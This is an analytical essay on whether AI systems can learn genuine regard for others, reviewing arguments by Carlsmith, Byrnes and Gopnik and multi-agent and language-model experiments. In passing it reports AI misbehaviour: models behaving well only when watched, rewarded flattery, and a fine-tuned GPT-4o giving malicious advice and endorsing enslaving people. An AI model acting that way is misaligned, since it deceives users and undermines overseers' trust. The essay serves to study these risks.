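The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds another argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He points out that language models have to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those ideas more likely to shape the models' later motivations. Natural selection could not have used the idea of genetic fitness to motivate people in this way, because people had no concept of it until recently. He adds that good behaviour in current models has carried over fairly well to unfamiliar situations, and that people who learn from unexpected bad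 behaviour should take this into account too.

The reply is that predicting what a kind person would say is not the same as caring. A novelist may write a convincing saint and a convincing poisoner, and neither character shows how the novelist treats her neighbours. A language model has also learned from the words of both kind and cruel people. Carlsmith agrees that a machine could know what honesty is without being motivated by it, and claims only that knowing what it is makes that motivation more likely.

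The reply is correct, but it shows only that kind words are not enough to prove concern. Children also learn to say sorry before they mean it. The comparison with the novelist is imperfect too, because we can find out how she behaves when she isn't writing, whereas a model has no private life in which to be a different character. We can only observe what it does across many situations, including those where giving a considerate answer means giving up something its training has rewarded. If it consistently gave up the reward, it would be giving weight to others' wishes in at least the sense that economists use, but this would not settle whether it did so for their sake.

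### Whether imitation would last

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text, partly by rewarding it for completing tasks. Byrnes thinks language models still get nearly all their abilities from imitation, though he admits this is not obvious. He argues that imitation will not take machines far beyond what people already know. To get further, he says, developers will need systems that search for whatever actions achieve a goal, and such systems are ruthless by default. A machine that started with the idea that lying is bad might end up avoiding only the lies that people would catch.

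A reader objected that a good enough imitation of people would include the way they invent things, and that people do this without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks that method would have to favour whatever worked, which would gradually dilute what the models had learned from human writing.

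For thousands of years, human societies have also kept the ideas that worked, and people still care about one another. But each baby inherits social instincts, and the models in the box would have no equivalent unless somebody had given them one, so Byrnes's worry is reasonable. He has not shown, though, that choosing ideas for their results must wear away considerate habits. A group of models that stopped trusting one another might also stop making progress, as Railton would expect.

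Carlsmith thinks safety may not depend on human-like concern. He would settle for a machine that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people or resist shutdown, even if its reasons would seem strange to us. Such a machine would be like the stranger who leaves the old man's bag alone without caring whether the man falls. But Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain machines cleverer than people.

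### Tame animals and good parents

People have occasionally raised a wolf or a chimpanzee from birth in a loving home, and Byrnes says these stories often end with somebody losing a limb. A dog raised the same way is usually safe, because people have bred dogs over many generations to live with humans. The contrast supports Yudkowsky's claim that a good upbringing works only on a creature whose nature is suited to it. It also suggests that being social is not enough, since chimpanzees are highly social but don't acquire human restraint from growing up in a human home. But these are anecdotes, and people are more likely to repeat the ones that end in injury.

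Developers who keep the best-behaved version of a model and discard the rest are doing something like breeding, but a breeder can select only for behaviour he sees. If he keeps the dogs that never steal food in front of him, he may get dogs that don't steal or dogs that wait until he leaves the room. Even real tameness is different from concern, since a cow may be easy to handle without caring what happens to the farmer.

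The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who ran the broccoli experiment with Betty Repacholi, compares the problem to bringing up children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, she points out that parents have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. She thinks the usual picture of morality as a bargain between independent people does not fit care, because a father gets nothing in return from a helpless baby. In her account, he extends his own interests to include the baby's rather than trading one against the other.

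Gopnik's account of care describes moral concern better than Railton's argument from the benefits of cooperation does, and such care would matter most if machines became so powerful that people had little to offer them. But the comparison with parenting puts people in the role of parents, and the parent's interests are the ones that expand. People who cared for a young machine might come to want what was good for it, while the machine learned only that people were useful. For this kind of care to protect people, the machine would have to do the caring. Human carers also have an evolutionary history, so the comparison does not avoid Yudkowsky's argument.

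Gopnik's carers help children form their own goals, and have to judge when to guide them and when to let them decide. Sympathy Reward lacks this quality. A machine that cared for people as Gopnik's carers do would let the old man carry his shopping.

### What experiments could settle

No experiment could show whether a machine that gave weight to others' goals but felt nothing would really care about them, because that depends on what we mean by caring. But researchers could test several of the disputed premises on artificial agents.

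Researchers could train four groups of agents to test whether company can affect those without a social drive. Two groups would get some reward when others did well, and two would not. Within each pair, one group would grow up among helpful agents and the other among selfish ones. Every agent would then get repeated chances to help, at some loss to itself, a stranger who could never return the help. If Yudkowsky's argument is right, helpful company would make little lasting difference to agents with no social reward, unless training had given them some other disposition that company could shape. If those agents kept helping long after they could have learned that they would get nothing in return, they would have learned something from others that their reward function did not give them. The researchers could also move some agents from helpful company to selfish company to see whether the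 effects of upbringing fade, as Byrnes expects.

Researchers could test the reply about imitation by taking a model trained on human writing and rewarding it for success at tasks where inconsiderate methods work best. If its considerate habits disappeared after a little of this training, Byrnes's worry would look well founded. To test Railton's claim that ethical sensitivity is hard to remove without damaging general intelligence, they could train a model to ignore harm to others and see whether it also got worse at unrelated problems.

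It would be harder to find out whether a machine uses what it knows about people's wishes to benefit them. Researchers could alter the part of a network that represents a person's wishes and see whether the machine's choices changed. But the choices of a machine that used this knowledge to manipulate the person for its own ends would change too, so researchers would also have to remove anything the machine could gain by pleasing the person.

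## Tests on artificial agents that learn from others

Most artificial agents in these experiments learn by trial and error, repeating the actions that earn high scores from their reward function. Designers can make an agent helpful by adding other agents' scores to its own, but the agent then learns only how to help, because the designers have already decided that the others matter. To test whether an agent can acquire regard for others by learning from them, researchers have to leave that regard out of the reward function and see whether the agent develops it anyway.

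### Social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, agents that each do what is best for themselves end up with less than if they had cooperated. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested agents in three such games. In the five-player version of Escape Room, each agent can stay where it is, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull it at the same time, the door opens and everyone standing there gets 10. The highest possible total is therefore 17, when three agents lose 1 each and the other two get 10 each. Agents that count only their own points learn never to pull the lever, so nobody gets anything.

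A fairly small weight on other agents' points is enough to make pulling worthwhile. Suppose two agents are already pulling, two are at the door, and the fifth has to choose. If it pulls, it loses 1 point and the two at the door gain 20 between them, which raises the average of the other four by 5. So it will pull if w, the weight it gives to that average, is greater than 1/5. But an agent that pulls alone achieves nothing, however large its w, so the agents also have to discover that pulling together works.

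The other two games last longer. In Clean Up, agents get a point for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if waste fills a river, and agents earn nothing for cleaning it. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so an agent that eats the last one in a patch destroys the patch for everyone. Agents can also fire a beam at one another, in which case the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

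### Writing others' rewards into the score

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents on Clean Up and told each agent what the other earned. They combined concern for the other with a dislike of inequality:

U = (α·own^ρ + (1 − α)·other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

"Own" and "other" are the rewards that each agent goes on to collect, and α is the weight on the agent's own. A lower ρ makes equal rewards more attractive, and if ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. In Clean Up, the researchers set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, so the other's reward had more than twice the weight of the agent's own.

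Suppose the agent can either split 10 points equally with the other or give the other all 10. Under a weighted sum with the same α, the equal split is worth 5 and giving everything away is worth 7, so the agent would give everything away. With ρ at 0.2, the values are 5 and about 1.7, so it shares equally.

Wei and colleagues made the game harder by having the cleaning tool fail half the time, and trained ten pairs with each method. They called an agent a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times in a round of 1,000 steps.

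| What each agent's score included | Pairs in which both cleaned | Points per round, both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 120 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0 of 10 | 180 |
| Own reward, less a penalty for inequality | 2 of 10 | 140 |
| Combined formula | 9 of 10 | 310 |

In every pair scored on its average reward, one agent did nearly all the cleaning while the other ate, and these pairs earned much less than those that shared the work. Both agents had the same stake in the total, so agents can give each other's rewards full weight and still settle into a bad arrangement. More selflessness did not always help either, as rewards and work both became much less equal when the researchers made α very small.

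The figures may not hold for larger groups, because the experiment used only two agents and α and ρ were chosen after a search for values that worked. When the cleaning tool worked every time, the formula led both agents to clean in only six of ten pairs. None of these agents learned regard from its partner, because the formula supplied it from the start. The experiment compares different kinds of regard but does not test how an agent could acquire one.

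### A guilt penalty taken from people

Designers usually manually set the weight an artificial agent gives to others' outcomes. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to derive it from human feelings. They used existing data on 40 people who had chosen between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too, and had rated their happiness every few rounds. Mehta and Shah estimated that, after a partner's bad result, participants' happiness fell 1.118 points further on a scale of 100 if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had. They used this difference as their measure of guilt.

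They then trained pairs of agents on a similar game. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payment, the agent lost the shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight, w. Suppose a lottery pays either 15 more or 15 less than its average. The partner gets the lower payment half the time, so the chooser loses an average of 7.5w points to guilt. An agent should take the lottery only if the lottery's average payment exceeds the safe payment by more than 7.5w.

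| Guilt weight | Average penalty for this lottery | Safe choices over all lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 8.4 | 45.9% |
| People in the original experiment | – | 48.4% |

Mehta and Shah conclude that the agents behaved most like people when given the guilt weight estimated from people. The evidence for this is very weak. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt, or with relief. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents only once with each weight. They acknowledge that the estimate is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption.

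The units also don't match, because 1.118 is a number of happiness points per bad result in the human data but multiplies a sum of money in the game. The data contain no evidence that a point of happiness is worth a unit of payment. A similar overall rate also doesn't show that agents and people chose the same lotteries. An agent that tossed a coin would choose the safe option half the time, which is closer to the human figure than 45.9 percent is.

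Even a well-measured penalty would give an agent only limited regard for its partner. It would discourage the agent from causing a bad result for the partner, but give it no reason to help when the partner's trouble has another cause.

### Estimating what others gain

The agents trained by Mohamed and colleagues come closer to learning about others by observation. During training, each agent has access to what the others see and do, but not to their scores. It learns from its own experience to predict its score in a given situation, then applies the same prediction to another agent's situation. In Escape Room, for example, an agent that has gone through the open door has learned that this brings 10 points, so it can work out what another agent gains by doing the same.

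The researchers then put these estimates into formulas like those Wei and colleagues used. They compare this to two parts of empathy: working out how another is doing, which the agents learn, and caring about it, which the researchers program in.

The estimates were good enough for cooperation. In Escape Room, agents that simply gave weight to others' estimated gains reached the best possible total. So did agents that disliked inequality and considered what each agent was likely to earn later. In Commons Harvest, agents of the first kind collected about twice as much as selfish agents. Agents that saw the true rewards collected even more, but nearly all the extra went to one of the seven agents.

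In Clean Up, the agents in the most productive group of five saw one another's true rewards and gave them positive weight. The group collected 1,530 apples a round, but its poorest member got none, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. A group whose agents estimated one another's rewards and disliked inequality collected about 12 percent fewer apples, but each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The first group shows that some agents can end up working while others eat even when all give one another the same weight, so a social animal that works while its companions eat is not necessarily more generous than they are.

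Among agents that disliked inequality, those that estimated rewards did better than those that saw them. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards mislead such an agent, because when it has just eaten an apple, it seems far ahead of a companion that is cleaning, although the companion will soon have apples to eat. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw true rewards stopped eating altogether. The agents that estimated rewards also looked ahead, so they could account for the companion's future apples. Looking ahead may explain their advantage better than estimating does. But when each agent could see only part of the map, looking ahead made inequality-averse agents cooperate less, whether they estimated the rewards or saw them.

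An agent that estimates rewards in this way judges others' rewards by what it would receive itself. The method works because all the agents value apples. In one test, Mohamed and colleagues had two of the five agents value each apple at 2 points and the others at 1. The groups still cooperated, but the agents that valued apples more did not get noticeably more of them, even in groups that saw the true rewards. In groups that estimated rewards, agents could not have detected the difference, because each applied its own valuation to everyone.

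The liquorice case would be harder still. If one agent earned points from apples and another lost points by eating them, an agent that relied on its own rewards would offer apples to both. Mohamed and colleagues say that their method can't handle agents rewarded for different events, and suggest that an agent might start from its own tastes and correct them by watching what others do.

### Working out what people value from what they do

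Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to make such corrections. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward function and learns how to behave, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning it watches behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out the main difficulty, that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A woman who drives to work by the coast road may like the view, dislike the motorway tolls, or both.

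Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used the method to teach agents how much people in a particular group help others. They recruited 300 American adults, 190 of whom described themselves as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game online. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen, close to a supply of onions. A second cook in the other half, which was really a computer program, had to walk much further for onions and sometimes called for help. The player could leave an onion on a counter between them, but this used up time in a round that lasted only a minute.

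In the first round, Latino players gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. The difference may not be purely cultural, because women made up 78 percent of the White group but 52 percent of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender also seemed to affect how people played. In the second round, players changed places, and half of them got help from the program. Those players gave away about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first, while the others gave away about as many as before. People, at least, learned something from the program's help, though perhaps only that sharing was a normal way to play.

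The researchers then extracted 2,958 short sequences in which a player picked up an onion and either gave it away or cooked it. They trained one agent on the Latino players' sequences and another on the White players', and each agent inferred a reward function. The function learned from the Latino players assigned a higher value to an onion reaching the other cook.

To test whether this carried over to new layouts, the researchers rearranged the kitchen in six ways, so that sharing took more steps than cooking in some layouts and fewer in others. Without further training, the agent that had learned from Latino players still placed a higher relative value on sharing in all six. The agent generalised, but only modestly, since the task and the two choices stayed the same.

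In the second test, agents could keep their money or give some to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players again gave more often than the one trained on White players. But the researchers had decided by hand that an onion in the other cook's possession corresponded to money in the other agent's account, and an onion in the agent's own pot to money in its own. They then carried over the values. Both agents valued having money themselves at 1, but the agent trained on Latino players valued the other agent having money at 0.27, and the one trained on White players at 0.08. Given those values, the difference in giving was to be expected. A large part of generalising would be recognising that soup and money are alike in this respect, and the researchers did that for the agents. No people played the money game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would have differed in it.

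The value also depended on whether the other agent had any money, not on how much. An agent could get the full 0.27 by keeping its neighbour at a single coin. People who pass an onion to a struggling cook may want to help more generously than that, but their play in one small game could not have shown it.

### Separating wants from altruism

Oliveira's experiment could not have distinguished a player who wanted the other cook to do well from one who just enjoyed putting onions on the counter. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) address this problem in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. They assume that each agent has wants of its own and gives a constant weight to the average of what its companions get. They show that watching an agent in one group is generally not enough to separate its wants from its altruism, but watching it in two sufficiently different groups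 can be.

Suppose Ann, a cook, passes plates to her colleague Ben, who gains 4 from each one. An observer can tell from what she gives up to do this that passing a plate is worth 3 to her. She may value the passing itself at 3 and give Ben's gain no weight, value it at 1 and give his gain a weight of ½, or value it at −1 and give his gain a weight of 1, the same as her own. When she works with Cara, who gains only 2 from each plate, passing one is worth 2 to Ann. Only the second explanation fits both cases, because 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 and 1 + ½ × 2 = 2.

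In reality the observer doesn't know what Ben and Cara gain either, and must work out everybody's wants and weights together. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method on simulated agents in randomly generated games. They measured error on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing. The error in estimating altruism was 0.024 when they observed agents in several groups, and 0.352 when they had the same amount of data from a single group.

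They also simulated a kitchen with three cooks, two of whom worked at a time. One wanted to cook, one wanted to deliver meals and one wanted both, and all three were selfish or slightly spiteful. After inferring what each cook wanted, the researchers built a partner that could give a cook's wants any weight they chose. It helped almost as effectively as a partner that was given the cooks' true wants from the start. When the researchers used another method, based on observations of only one pair, giving the cook's wants more weight did not make the cook better off and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was trying to satisfy wants the cook didn't have.

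The good partner had learned only from selfish and spiteful cooks, so its generosity cannot have come from them. The researchers set how much weight it gave to what others wanted. In these machines, knowing what others want is separate from giving it weight, so designers can change one without changing the other. If they had made the weight negative, the same knowledge would have made the partner an effective saboteur.

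Oliveira's agents took the weight they gave to others from the people they watched, which looks more like learning concern from others. But they did so because the researchers had them adopt the inferred reward function as their own. A market researcher can work out what customers value without starting to value it. Yudkowsky's point that a kind upbringing only works on a mind equipped to respond to it applies here, though these agents were equipped with an instruction to copy rather than a set of social instincts. An agent with that instruction would adopt cruelty just as readily from cruel players.

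Villin and Dimitrakakis's approach might also help with studying animals, since researchers could watch a chimpanzee with several partners that like different foods. But it assumes that an agent gives everyone the same weight, which isn't true of most people or of rats that free only rats of familiar strains.

### Spreading virtues from agent to agent

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose that virtues could spread through a population of agents by social learning. New agents would watch how more experienced ones act, including how they handle conflicts between goals, and pick up stable habits such as honesty and fairness. The examples could be imperfect, and could come from people, selected records of good behaviour or programs that follow a rough rule such as avoiding obvious harm. The learners would refine these habits by dealing with others.

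Ghasemi and Crowley propose a research plan and report no experiment of their own. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave an agent a template for honest behaviour and penalised it for departing from it. The larger the penalty, the more often the agent acted honestly. This method can make an agent honest, but the agent learned from a penalty rather than from being around others who were honest. They also point out that the agent was alone in a very simple game.

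Their plan includes two useful tests of whether an agent has acquired a virtue. Researchers could replace the agent's companions, or stop rewarding the good behaviour, and see whether it continues. An agent that had only been fitting in should change in the first case, and one that had only been pursuing rewards should change in the second. Passing both tests would still not show that the agent is concerned for others. Someone brought up to write thank-you letters may keep writing them for life, even once nobody would notice if he stopped, without feeling any warmth toward the people who receive them.

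Ghasemi and Crowley also ask whether all such guidance must become a single number for the agent to maximise. If so, they say, that may be a limit of reinforcement learning itself. Using a single number would make it harder to represent another's refusal as a claim on the agent, because a large enough gain could always outweigh the refusal. They suggest adding a fixed filter that rules out some actions before the agent chooses. Such a filter could stop an agent from taking the neighbour's bicycle, but the designers would have to know in advance which actions to forbid.

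### Language models

A large language model learns from others first by predicting human writing and then from people's ratings of its answers. In the second stage, developers ask people which of two answers is better. A second program learns to predict these ratings, and its predictions become the reward function for further training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat learning from comparisons as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, because both recover a reward function from what people do. The first stage resembles the boy who takes soup to his neighbours because his family does, and the second resembles the boy who wants his family's approval. Raters can reward only what they see in an answer, so they may reward flattery as well as consideration.

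In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play games about sharing. In one, each player could keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o almost always contributed, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, usually kept its points. Neither had any use for points, so GPT-4o gave up nothing it evidently wanted by contributing. And o1 may have treated the game as a textbook problem, to which the usual answer is to keep the points. The results therefore don't show that GPT-4o was kind or that o1 was greedy.

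Considerate habits in a language model can be fragile. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-4o on examples in which it supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The retrained model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that machines should enslave people when asked questions unrelated to code. Retraining on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

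The comparison suggests that the model learned something about the kind of character who would deceive a user, not just a bad way of writing code. This counts against the hope that considerate habits learned from human writing will survive any later training. It also somewhat supports the idea that a model's good habits are linked, since damage to one spread to others. If so, training in one kind of considerate behaviour might also improve other kinds, though this experiment did not test that.

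Groups of language models can form conventions without being told to. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired models at random and had each choose a name from a list. Partners gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they did not. Each model had a record of only its own recent rounds, but the whole population came to use one name. Since matching earned both partners points, no model had to give anything up, which makes the convention more like driving on the same side of the road than like agreeing not to steal.

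In some experiments, these systems have been as persuasive as people, or more so. They may have judged well what would move each person, or they may have produced good arguments faster. Either way, a system can succeed in persuading someone to give to charity, for example, whether or not she wanted to be persuaded or is later glad of it. A canvasser who respected her wishes would sometimes leave with nothing, which would count as a failure if success were measured by donations.

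### Cooperation against outsiders

Agents that work well together can still harm others. If most of a large group of AI agents joined an attack on an outside company, their cooperation would not protect the company, just as the bonds among male chimpanzees do not protect the neighbours those males attack.

We could not infer the agents' motives from how many took part. Some might be pursuing a goal that their training had rewarded, and others might be copying the agents around them. An agent that joined in need not be hostile to the company or loyal to the group, since an agent with no regard for anyone could cooperate because it was useful. The rest might have held back out of concern for the company, or only because they were busy with something else.
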